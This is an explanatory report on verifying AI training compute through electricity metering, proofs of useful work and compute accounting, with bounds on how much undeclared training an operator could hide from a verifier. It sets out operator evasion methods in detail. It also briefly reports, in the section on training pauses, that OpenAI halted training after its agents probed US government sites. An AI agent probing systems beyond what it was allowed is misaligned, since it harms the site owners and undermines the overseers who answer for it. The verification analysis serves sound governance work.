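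*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski and Weinstein, 2026) describes a method for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in AI training. Each time a chip multiplies two matrices, it has a small chance of also producing a certificate. The extra computation is a negligible share of the total for large matrices, according to *Consensus from Real-World Computation*, the Fields Institute's summary of a talk on the method.

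Suppose a certificate appears once in every 10^23 operations on average. A site that produced 400 certificates would have performed about 4 × 10^25 operations. The standard error of this estimate would be about 5%, so a verifier could set a floor two standard errors lower, at 3.6 × 10^25.

The floor holds only if nobody can obtain certificates with less work. Komargodski and Weinstein reduce this assumption to an unproven conjecture about how hard it is to solve a large batch of related equations. The floor also leaves out arithmetic other than matrix multiplication. The 2025 version of *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* estimates that matrix multiplication makes up at least 50%, and often 70% to 80%, of the computing in neural-network training.

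A certificate does not show that the multiplication was useful. Pearl uses this kind of proof, and its miners earn certificates by multiplying random matrices. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* reports that random matrices and those from real models have different statistical patterns, but that a miner can easily imitate a real model's patterns. The certificates can therefore support a floor on hardware operations, but they cannot raise the floor on training compute above zero.

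The certificates do not identify the hardware either. Mining software released with the same study produced accepted results on both an NVIDIA gaming chip and an AMD data-center chip, and it also ran on ordinary processors. An operator could present certificates from another site as its own unless the verifier could link them to the chips under inspection.

### Timed challenges

A verifier can make that link by choosing the work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending matrix multiplications to a chip and checking both the answers and how long they take. Only a chip with fast matrix circuits can reply in time, and sending the matrices to a distant data center would cause a noticeable delay.

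Checking an answer takes far less computing than producing it. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. A verifier can check the result by comparing random combinations of rows and columns, which takes less than a thousandth as many operations. An incorrect answer is very unlikely to pass several such comparisons.

The resulting floor covers only the challenges. If they occupied a chip for 1% of the period, the floor would not include any computing done in the other 99%. Challenges that filled the whole period would raise the floor close to the chip's full capacity but leave no time for the operator's own work.

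## How much undeclared work a meter leaves room for

A verifier who has confirmed the declared work took place still has to ask what else the chips did. An operator could train one model openly and another in secret in the same data center. If an agreement limits training, the verifier needs an upper bound on this undeclared work.

The undeclared operations can be at most the ceiling on total operations minus the declared operations. Suppose the operator of the example site declares 1.8 × 10^26 operations and the verifier confirms them all. The site's 16-bit ceiling for H100s is 1.1 × 10^27, which leaves room for about 9 × 10^26 undeclared operations, five times as many as the operator declared. To lower this limit, the verifier has to find out how much electricity or chip time the declared work used.

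### Compute accounting

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses the term "compute accounting" for methods of estimating how much computing a cloud customer has used. Baker and colleagues extend the term to cover checking for undeclared work. The verifier uses power meters and other sensors to estimate all the computing done at a data center, subtracts the declared work it has checked, and investigates if too much is left over.

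The scheme accounts for computing rather than the other resources that AI development needs because AI chips are fairly specialized and large clusters of them take up a lot of space, while data and algorithms take up almost none. Electricity is less suitable to account for because it has so many other uses and can be difficult to trace from a power plant to every user. AI data centers do stand out by using a lot of power in a small area, but an operator could spread its chips over many buildings. The scheme therefore uses power meters to measure computing at known sites.

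Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. The simplest uses chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The verifier counts the chip-hours at the site, for example with meters on the power distribution units, and calculates how many the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per chip-hour × MFU)

If the example site has 59,000 H100s, they run for about 127 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose the operator declares 9 × 10^25 operations. At an assumed MFU of 40%, that work would take about 63 million chip-hours, or half the total. The operator might have used the other half to train a second model of the same size. Or it might have trained only the declared model, using software that reached an MFU of 20%.

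The verifier has to assume a high MFU, because an operator that did better than the assumed figure would have chip-hours left over to use in secret. But a high assumption causes false alarms for honest operators with inefficient software. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on the best MFU that operators can achieve in practice, instead of a large overestimate. The verifier could also help honest operators reach that level.

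Another method estimates the number of hardware operations from the chips' power draw and compares it with the declared number. Recomputation complicates the comparison because the repeated operations would look undeclared. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a 10^25-operation run, there are 5 × 10^24 of these repeated operations. An agreement could limit recomputation, but Baker and colleagues warn that banning it would make training substantially less efficient. The method is easier to apply when chips are answering users' requests, which normally involves no recomputation.

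The estimate can also be ambiguous, because the same power readings may fit several kinds of work with different numbers of operations. Baker and colleagues show how an operator could exploit this with two servers. The first server's readings are consistent with 100 operations of work A or 200 of work B, and the second server's with 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator does 200 operations of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, but declares 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. It has hidden 200 operations but can still produce genuine results for everything it declared. The verifier could reject the declaration as inefficient, since swapping the two jobs between the servers would have produced twice as much of each.

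The third method checks whether the pattern of a chip's power draw or other physical signals matches the declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested a version of this method on a single chip and found that it can reveal undeclared training, but the method identifies the kind of work, not the number of operations. A meter for a whole facility shows less detail. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), such a meter detects the regular rhythm of training steps, so other work with a similar rhythm also triggers it. Baker and colleagues say an operator might also be able to compress the declared work into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern, which would free chip time for other work.

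### Why the weak floor returns

To subtract the declared work from a meter reading, the verifier first has to convert it into energy. The verifier can confirm how many declared operations took place by re-running samples or using similar methods, but these don't show how much energy the operator used for them. The verifier can therefore safely subtract only the least energy that the declared work could have taken. If the work normally takes more than that, an honest operator will appear to have energy left over.

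Suppose an operator declares 8 operations, each of which takes between 2 and 4 joules. Overhead takes between 10 and 15 joules, and an undeclared operation takes at least 1 joule. If the meter shows 40 joules, the declared work may have used only 16 and the overhead only 10, leaving 14 joules that could have powered up to 14 undeclared operations. But the declared work may also have used 28 joules and the overhead 12, leaving no energy for undeclared operations.

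Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much undeclared work an operator could hide in this way on one machine. They assume that the verifier can trust the meter, that all the declared work really ran, and that the operator controls everything else. They ignore the meter's random errors.

### Deriving the bound

The calculation starts with a rule for raising an alarm. An honest operator might have used the most energy possible for the declared work, on top of the highest possible overhead, so the verifier can raise an alarm only if

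metered energy > declared operations × highest energy per declared operation + highest overhead energy

In the small example, the limit is 8 × 4 + 15 = 47 joules. The rule has no lower limit because undeclared work can only add to the energy used, so a low reading is not a sign of hidden work.

An operator who wants to hide as much work as possible does the declared work with as little energy as it can, keeps overhead to a minimum, and spends everything up to the alarm limit on undeclared work. This gives the energy limit:

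energy limit = (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

Each "range" is the highest value minus the lowest. In the example, the energy limit is (8 × 2 + 5) ÷ 1 = 21 operations. The operator can hide more energy use when it declares more work.

The chips must also have time to do the undeclared work. Suppose the machine in the example can perform 20 operations in the declared number format during the metering period, or 40 in a faster format. The 8 declared operations take up at least 40% of the period. In the remaining 60%, the machine can perform at most 24 operations in the faster format. The general formula for this capacity limit is

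capacity limit = share of time left over × operations the machine could perform in the whole period in the undeclared format

The capacity limit falls as the operator declares more work, because less time is left. Undeclared work cannot exceed either limit, so the bound is the smaller of the two, which is 21 operations in the example.

Kimpson and colleagues express the bound as a fraction of the machine's declared-format capacity, the number of operations it could perform in that format running at its rated speed throughout. In the example, the capacity is 20 operations, so the bound is 21 ÷ 20 = 1.05. The machine could have performed 29 operations in total, 8 declared and 21 undeclared, which is more than its capacity of 20. This is possible because the undeclared format is twice as fast.

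### The result for an A100

On an A100, the declared work in the analysis uses 16-bit numbers and the undeclared work uses 8-bit integers. The calculation needs these figures:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Declared work, lowest and highest energy per operation | 1.10 and 2.19 pJ |
| Undeclared 8-bit work, lowest energy per operation | 0.51 pJ |
| Overhead, difference between highest and lowest | 41.2 W |
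| Rated 16-bit speed | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Rated 8-bit speed | 624 trillion operations per second |

The figures for declared work are averages that include idle power, even though the formula counts overhead separately. This does not distort the result much, because the formula uses only the difference between the two averages, which largely cancels out the idle power. The formula does no such subtraction for undeclared work, so it needs a marginal figure there. Kimpson and colleagues used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty around their measurement, to avoid underestimating how much an operator could hide.

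Declared utilization is the share of the chip's declared-format capacity that the declared work uses. At 42% declared utilization, the A100 performs about 131 trillion declared operations per second. The energy for each operation can vary by 1.09 pJ, so the operator can hide about 143 watts of undeclared work. The overhead adds 41 watts, for a total of 184 watts. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that can power about 361 trillion undeclared operations per second.

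The capacity limit is almost the same. With 58% of the time left over, an A100 running at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second could average about 362 trillion over the whole period. Dividing either result by 312 trillion gives 1.16, the highest the bound can reach, because at a lower declared utilization the operator has less energy to hide, and at a higher one it has less time.

If the undeclared work also has to use 16-bit numbers, each operation takes at least 0.76 pJ and the format no longer has a speed advantage. The highest value of the bound is then 0.66, at a declared utilization of 34%. The next table applies the formulas at several levels of declared utilization:

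| Declared utilization | Energy limit, 8-bit | Capacity limit, 8-bit | Bound, 8-bit undeclared work | Bound, 16-bit undeclared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 34% | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

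*All values are fractions of the A100's 16-bit capacity.*

The meter leaves the most room for undeclared work when declared work runs at close to normal speed. Most large training runs achieve 30% to 40% of their chips' rated speed, and in that range the 8-bit bound is between 0.90 and 1.11.

At 42% utilization, there could be more than two and a half times as many undeclared operations as declared ones. An operator that declared and proved a run of 4 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold, could have performed another 10^25 without triggering the alarm.

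At its rated speed, one A100 can perform about 2.4 × 10^21 16-bit operations in 90 days. If the result for one chip applied to every chip at a site, about 3,600 A100s would be enough to hide 10^25 operations.

A better meter would not reduce the fraction of the machine's capacity that the operator could use for undeclared work, because the calculation already assumes a perfect meter. A longer monitoring period would not reduce it either, because the energy the operator can hide and the machine's capacity both grow in proportion to the length of the period.

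### How far the result can be trusted

The bound of 1.16 assumes that the declared and undeclared work both use as little energy as possible while the overhead is at its lowest. Kimpson and colleagues do not show that a chip can meet all these conditions in the same period. In practice, they hid undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case under their assumptions lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

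The capacity limit is also set high, because it uses the A100's rated speeds. Using the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached lowers the bound to 0.91. An operator with better software might come closer to the rated speeds, so the verifier cannot rely on the lower figure.

Other gaps in the evidence could make the bound of 1.16 too low. The measurements come from a single model of chip, and the researchers could not control its clock speed, although an operator can. If a slower clock and lower voltage cut the lowest figure for declared work by a factor of 1.5, from 1.10 to 0.73 pJ, the bound would rise to about 1.28 with everything else unchanged. Undeclared operations might also use less energy at a lower voltage, which would raise the bound further.

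The readings came from the chip's internal energy counter, whereas a verifier would use an external meter. That meter's readings would also include the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which the verifier knows only within a range. The wider that range, the more energy an operator can use for undeclared work without detection.

Scaling the result up to a data center adds another uncertainty, because an operator can divide the declared work among thousands of chips in any way and use different number formats on different chips. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate a precise bound for a whole facility, so the figure of 3,600 chips gives only a rough idea of the scale.

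### Observing the clock and re-running the work

A verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work. The figure of 1.16 already depends on the verifier having confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which narrows the range for that work to 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Without that confirmation, the range would be 0.786 to 19.5 pJ.

Kimpson and colleagues then consider a series of further restrictions, each added to the ones before. The first is to observe the chip's clock speed and how far its data travels. Knowing the clock speed would also reveal the voltage, which depends on it. The researchers suggest three ways to find the clock speed:

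- The chip could report it in a form that the verifier can authenticate.
- The facility could lock all its chips to a fixed speed.
- An antenna next to the rack might pick up the speed from the chips' electromagnetic emissions.

They say that none of these is ready for use. They also give no value for the bound at this stage.

The verifier can next re-run the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy used. This replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation with a single measured value and a small margin for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a margin of 0.05 pJ per operation, which lowers the bound on undeclared work from 1.16 to 0.34.

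The margin is only partly based on measurements. The 2% to 3% spread between A100s amounts to 0.02 to 0.04 pJ, which would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32. Differences between chip generations, cooling systems or software could be larger, but the researchers have not measured them. If the margin were 0.2 pJ, as it might be between chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54.

Re-running the work helps little if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed. The operator could have done the same work at a speed that takes up to a third less energy than the one the verifier measures. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the bound would then stay at about 1, hardly better than before. The reduction to 0.34 therefore depends on a way of observing the clock that nobody can yet deploy.

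The work also has to run somewhere that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters", which have not been built yet. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, while the operator would supervise their use and restrict what information could leave the building. The operator would also have to hand over its programs and data, or at least let the cluster use them.

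### Assumptions about the undeclared work

The verifier cannot re-run undeclared work to measure how much energy it used, so it has to allow for the operations that use the least energy. On the A100, these are 8-bit multiplications of zeros. Using the energy per operation of useful work instead would lower the upper bound on how much undeclared work could have been done.

Kimpson and colleagues used the lower limit from their transformer-block tests, 2.53 pJ per operation. If the undeclared work is like the work in those tests, the same hidden energy can power about a fifth as many operations, and the bound falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

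This reduction comes from an assumption, not from the verifier's observations. The tested block came from a single layer of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and an operator could look for useful work that takes less energy.

The remaining restriction narrows the range of overhead. The chip in this scenario is busy with declared or undeclared work throughout the period and always has data in its memory. The widest range starts at 62.9 watts, the reading from an A100 that has not yet run any program. Leaving out readings from chips without a program and data loaded raises the lowest figure to 73.4 watts. After allowing for possible sensor error, the width of the range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, which lowers the bound from 0.071 to 0.059.

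About 70% of the remaining 0.059 comes from overhead. If a trusted sensor at the site measured the overhead directly, the only uncertainty left would be the sensor's error, about 8.5 watts, and the bound would be 0.030. The sensor would have to distinguish overhead from the energy used for computing, which an ordinary power meter cannot do.

| Information or assumption added | Bound | A100s needed to hide 10^25 operations in 90 days | What it requires |
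|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 | 3,600 | The operator's cooperation in checking the work |
| Clock speed and data movement known | no figure | – | Equipment or controls that are not yet ready for use |
| Declared work re-run | 0.34 | 12,000 | The operator's cooperation, trusted clusters and a known clock speed |
| Undeclared work takes at least as much energy as the tested transformer blocks | 0.071 | 58,000 | An assumption about what the operator would hide |
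| Chips always have a program and data loaded | 0.059 | 70,000 | An assumption about how the operator runs the chips |

*Each row includes the conditions in the rows above it. The numbers of chips assume that the result for one chip applies to every chip at the site.*

### Assuming a 16-bit format

A verifier might instead assume that the undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers. The bound is then 0.66 if the verifier knows only the meter reading and the declared format, and 0.23 if the verifier also re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed. The 16-bit assumption cannot be combined with the one about transformer blocks, because both replace the same number, the lowest energy per undeclared operation.

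Recent experiments cast some doubt on Kimpson and colleagues' view that secret frontier training would almost certainly use a 16-bit format. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using both 8-bit integers and a 16-bit format for each size. On six tests of common-sense reasoning, the smaller model averaged 57.0% with 8-bit integers and 56.9% with the 16-bit format, and the larger one averaged 64.3% and 64.5%.

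The larger run took only about 3.6 × 10^21 operations (counting six per parameter per token), less than a two-thousandth of the European threshold. The method also gives each block of 32 numbers a shared scaling factor, which the A100 and H100 do not support directly. The experiments therefore do not show that an operator could train a frontier model this way on A100s.

The assumption is weaker for newer chips. Blackwell chips support 8-bit floating-point numbers with shared scaling factors. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports that language models with billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens in this format, were as accurate as models trained with 16-bit numbers. If an operator declares 16-bit work on such chips, the verifier should consider the possibility of undeclared training in the 8-bit format, which is faster and uses less energy.

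### Equipment that would count operations directly

Better hardware could make some of these assumptions unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. These second processors could combine their records across a data center and certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. The verifier would then not have to work out the number of operations from energy use.

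No such system exists yet. Petrie and colleagues believe some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. The enclosures would have to resist tampering by governments, and every party would have to trust the factories that made them.

External sensors would not need new chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that keeping the margin of error small might require one sensor for every AI chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. They consider external sensors most suitable for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. That share may become harder to tolerate as developers find ways to reach the same capabilities with fewer operations and the total amount of available computing grows.

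## Which verification questions each bound can answer

A meter reading puts an upper bound on how much computing was done, which is enough to answer some verification questions. The lower bound from energy alone is zero, so any question that requires proof of a minimum amount of computing needs other evidence.

The next table lists the questions a verifier is most likely to ask. For questions about a threshold, a low reading is one below the minimum energy needed to reach the threshold, which is 19.7 GWh for 10^26 operations at 16 bits on H100s. The answers assume that the meter records all of the site's electricity and that none of the site's chips are more efficient than the verifier thinks.

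| Question | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| Could this site have exceeded the threshold in this period? | No | It had enough energy, which decides nothing |
| Did it exceed the threshold? | No | Energy alone cannot say |
| Is a reported figure too high? | Yes, if the figure is above the ceiling | The figure is possible but unproven |
| Is a reported figure too low? | Perhaps, but the true number is no higher than the ceiling | Energy cannot refute the figure, but energy far above what the report explains justifies an inspection |
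| Has the site shut down? | Yes, if the reading is near zero | Something is drawing power, though not necessarily AI chips |
| Has training stopped while other services continue? | Only a near-zero reading confirms it, and then the services have stopped too | Total energy cannot tell |
| Which model did the site train, and was the work training or inference? | No answer, except that there was little of either | No answer |

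In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe an asymmetry that affects most kinds of verification. A state can easily prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but to prove that it lacks one, it may have to give the verifier a lot of varied evidence. With electricity, the asymmetry is reversed. A low reading easily proves that a certain amount of computing did not take place, but even a high reading does not prove that any did.

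### Could the site have exceeded the threshold?

The answer is no for as long as the metered energy stays below the minimum. How long that lasts depends on the size of the site:

time below the minimum = minimum energy ÷ mean draw

The next table applies this to four site sizes and two thresholds. It covers the H100 and NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, at the lower of its two reported power ratings.

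| Mean draw | 10^26, H100, 16-bit | 10^26, Rubin, 16-bit | 10^26, Rubin, 4-bit | 10^25, H100, 16-bit | 10^25, Rubin, 16-bit | 10^25, Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 819 days | 521 days | 60 days | 82 days | 52 days | 6 days |
| 10 MW | 82 days | 52 days | 6 days | 8 days | 5 days | 14 hours |
| 100 MW | 8 days | 5 days | 14 hours | 20 hours | 12.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 946 MW | 21 hours | 13 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.3 hours | 9 minutes |

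The last row uses Epoch AI's September 2026 figure for the power capacity of Colossus 2. The site may draw less than that. EPRI points out that a data center with a peak capacity of 100 megawatts will probably not use that much around the clock. If Colossus 2 averaged half its capacity, every time in the row would double, but the longest would still be under two days.

For a 1-megawatt site of H100s, one electricity reading a year is enough to rule out 10^26 operations at 16 bits. A 10-megawatt site can stay below the minimum energy needed for that many operations for most of a typical training run. At 100 megawatts, the maximum number of operations the electricity could have supported passes 10^26 within days, even though the site may have done nothing unusual.

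Reading the meter more often does not help with large sites, because a training run can last for months and the verifier has to add up the ceilings for all the hours in it. A 100-megawatt site uses far less than 19.7 GWh in any single hour, but this shows only that the site did not perform 10^26 operations in that hour.

The times in the table are based on rated power and speed. A verifier who halves the datasheet figure as a safety margin would have to halve the times as well.

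### Did it exceed the threshold?

Energy use above the minimum does not by itself show that a site passed the threshold. The example site used 11 times the 19.7 GWh minimum for 10^26 operations. It could have trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, or it could have spent the three months answering customers' requests with many of its chips idle. Proving that it passed the threshold would require checking the work itself, for example by re-running samples.

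### Is a reported figure too high?

An operator who is secretly training a second model could overstate the computing done for the declared work to explain the extra electricity. Operators may otherwise have little reason to overstate their computing, since a higher figure can bring more regulation.

As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite economists who have compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and taken discrepancies as a sign that the official figures were exaggerated. That comparison relies on a typical relation between energy and output, so it produces an estimate, and accurate growth figures could look exaggerated if the economy had become unusually efficient. The ceiling on computing avoids this problem because it is calculated for the most efficient operation possible.

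Suppose a site of H100s averages 10 megawatts for 90 days, using 21.6 GWh. Its 16-bit ceiling is 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Allowing for 8-bit work and halving the datasheet figure raises the ceiling to 4.4 × 10^26. If the operator reports 10^27 operations, that total exceeds the higher ceiling even after subtracting the 30% error that the European Commission's guidelines allow. The verifier would then have to determine whether the report is false or whether the site has an unmetered generator or newer chips.

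A higher reading, such as 216 GWh, would make the reported figure possible without confirming it.

### Is a reported figure too low?

Under-reporting is the more obvious way to evade a threshold, and an energy reading cannot show that a reported figure is too low. Suppose the operator of the example site reports a single training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. At an MFU of 40%, that run would have used about 11 of the site's 216 GWh. The other 205 GWh could have powered a much larger unreported run, or it could have gone to customers' requests and failed experiments. If the MFU was only 2%, the reported run would account for the entire reading.

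Still, the gap is a good reason to inspect the site. An MFU of 2% would be extraordinarily low for a large training run, and an operator who used the electricity for something else should have records of it. Such records help because, as Harack and colleagues explain, computing power is finite, so the more of it the operator can account for, the less remains for prohibited work. In this example, the operator has accounted for about 5% of the electricity.

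A low electricity reading limits how much computing the operator could have left out of its report. If the site had used only 1.5 GWh, H100s there could have done at most 7.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations. The operator might still have reported too little, but could not have passed 10^25 operations at that site.

### Has the site shut down?

If an agreement requires a site to close, a near-zero reading confirms that it has. To rule out 10^25 operations over 90 days, average power would have to be below about 0.9 megawatts for a site of H100s working at 16 bits, or about 66 kilowatts for a site of Rubins working at 4 bits. Lighting, alarms and office equipment might use part of the 66 kilowatts.

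The operator also has to switch the servers off. Suppose the example site has 59,000 H100s and the operator stops all work but leaves the servers on. An idle eight-chip server draws 1.86 kilowatts, so the site would draw about 14 megawatts before cooling. After 60 days, it would have used enough electricity for 10^26 16-bit operations, even though its chips had done no computing. The meter reading would look the same as that of a smaller site working at full speed.

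A high reading does not prove that the operator broke the agreement, since other equipment in the building may be using the power. A near-zero reading could come from a site with its own unmetered turbines. Infrared images can help in both cases because they show whether the building is giving off heat. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising for finding hidden data centers, but warn that an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

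### Has training stopped while other services continue?

A company may stop training new models but keep its existing services running. OpenAI announced a pause of this kind in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company expected to have to pause again.

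According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI's pause applied to training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its "most capable models". Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a customer's request. Under that wording, OpenAI could still train less capable models and run its best ones without tools.

An outsider could not have confirmed such a pause from total electricity use. EPRI reports that in recent years OpenAI and Google have devoted similar amounts of power to training and inference. Suppose a 100-megawatt site divides its power equally between the two. If training stops and its servers sit idle, the site's draw falls to about 62 megawatts. Several other events could produce the same drop:

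- The site receives fewer requests than usual.
- The operator takes some servers out of service for repairs.
- The operator continues training and turns customers away instead.

The power draw might also stay at 100 megawatts during a real pause, because the operator can use the freed chips to answer more requests or to train a model that the pause does not cover.

The ceiling does not help either, because a site of H100s drawing 62 megawatts would use more than the minimum energy for 10^26 16-bit operations after about 13 days. A near-zero reading would confirm that training had stopped at the site, but power would fall that low only if all the site's other services had stopped too.

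People inside the company would know whether a run had stopped. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, since they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many employees are involved in the deception and how loyal they are.

### Which model was it, and was the work training or inference?

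Neither bound can show how a site's computing was divided among models, or whether the site trained any. On the same hardware, training ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each could use as much electricity as training one model with 9 × 10^25, but only the larger model would pass the European threshold. The site could also use that much electricity answering requests, without training a model.

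Patterns over time in a site's power draw or a chip's supply current can give some information about the type of work being done. But Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that detailed readings from equipment inside a data center could not reliably identify the work, even if the operator did not try to disguise it.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical on chips meant for inference. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with one another but have a slow connection to the rest of the data center. That connection can carry text requests and answers but is too slow for the gradients that chips exchange in a large training run. Even at their full rated 16-bit speed, 128 H100s would need about two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations by themselves.

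Scher and Thiergart believe that minor changes to existing technology would be enough. Inspectors would need physical access to the site and would have to monitor it, but they would not need to see the operator's code.

### Clearing a violator and accusing a complier

A verifier can wrongly clear a site that broke the rules or wrongly accuse one that followed them. With energy data, it can clear a violator if it sets the ceiling too low, for example because it overlooked a generator or underestimated what the chips could do. It can accuse a compliant site if it treats high electricity use as proof of a violation, or if the ceiling is too low and an honest operator reports a number above it.

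A wider safety margin reduces the risk of clearing a violator but leaves more honest sites uncleared. Suppose a site of H100s uses 15 GWh during a monitoring period. That is below the 19.7 GWh minimum, so the verifier clears the site. If the verifier widens the margin by halving the datasheet figure, the minimum falls to 9.8 GWh and the verifier can no longer clear the site. The wider margin adds no evidence against the site, so the verifier makes a false accusation only if it treats "not cleared" as "suspicious".

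A small example shows why that would be a mistake. Suppose a verifier monitors 100 large sites, 5 of which have secretly exceeded a limit on training. All 5 have high readings, since they could not have exceeded the limit without using a lot of electricity. Of the 95 honest sites, 76 also have high readings because they answer customers' requests around the clock. The chance that a site with a high reading is a violator is

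5 ÷ (5 + 76) ≈ 6%

Before looking at any meter, the verifier would have put the chance of a violation at 5% for each site, so a high reading barely changes that estimate. If the verifier accused all 81 sites, 76 of the accusations would be false. If it inspected 10 of the 81 at random, it would miss all 5 violators about half the time. The 19 low readings are much more informative, because the verifier can clear all of those sites.

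High readings are stronger evidence of violations when few honest sites have a reason to use much electricity. If the rule required all 100 sites to close, perhaps only 5 of the 95 honest ones would still draw substantial power for a permitted purpose. Half of the high readings would then come from violators.

States will accept more risk of error when a violation could do them less harm. Harack and colleagues compare two weapons treaties. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought hidden violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Harack and colleagues expect that states may demand a high degree of certainty for AI because of its potential strategic value. For energy monitoring,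 that would mean wide margins, fewer cleared sites and more inspections.

### Energy monitoring as a first screen

Supporters of energy monitoring see it as a cheap way to decide where to look more closely. Wasil and colleagues list it among the methods a state can use without the other side's permission. They do not expect it to be enough on its own, and recommend combining several imperfect methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

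Some uses of energy data don't require an estimate of operations. If states had to declare their data centers, a verifier could check electricity grid data for large loads that don't match any declared site. Harack and colleagues believe that even very coarse data could reveal undisclosed data centers in this way. The largest training sites are hard to overlook. EPRI put the power draw of a leading training run at 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025, and reports that one cluster in Memphis accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

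A screen could also reduce the number of small sites that need an inspection. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could divide a large training run among sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. At 1,500 watts per chip, a site with 5,000 H100s would draw 7.5 megawatts and take 109 days to use the 16-bit minimum energy for 10^26 operations. One reading every three months could therefore show that such a site had not performed that many operations by itself. It could not rule out that a group of sites had performed them together, because thirteen such sites would draw almost 100 megawatts and pass the minimum in a little over eight days.

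Critics argue that the method is too coarse for the sites that matter most. Large data centers use more than the minimum energy in normal operation, so a screen would flag nearly all of them. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power draw alone constrains hidden computing "only weakly".

The problem is likely to get worse. EPRI found that the peak power of the largest training runs had grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018, and assumed that hardware efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year. If both trends continue, a leading site will take about two-thirds less time each year to pass the minimum for a fixed threshold.

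An operator can also try to defeat the screen. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could put a data center inside a power plant or disguise it as another facility that uses a lot of energy. Harack and colleagues point out that a state may also not want to reveal details of its electricity grid, because an adversary could use them in an attack. They suggest that a secure computer could compare one state's declarations with the other's intelligence and release only the answers to agreed questions. Even then, either side might learn more from the answers than intended.

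The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that coarse measurements may miss smaller violations, and Harack and colleagues expect such data to reveal very little about the computing inside a data center. For an undeclared building or a site of a few megawatts, checking electricity use first makes sense because it can show whether an inspection is necessary. For a site of 100 megawatts or more, the verifier can expect a high reading, so they should plan for an inspection from the start. Metering is still useful there as part of compute accounting.
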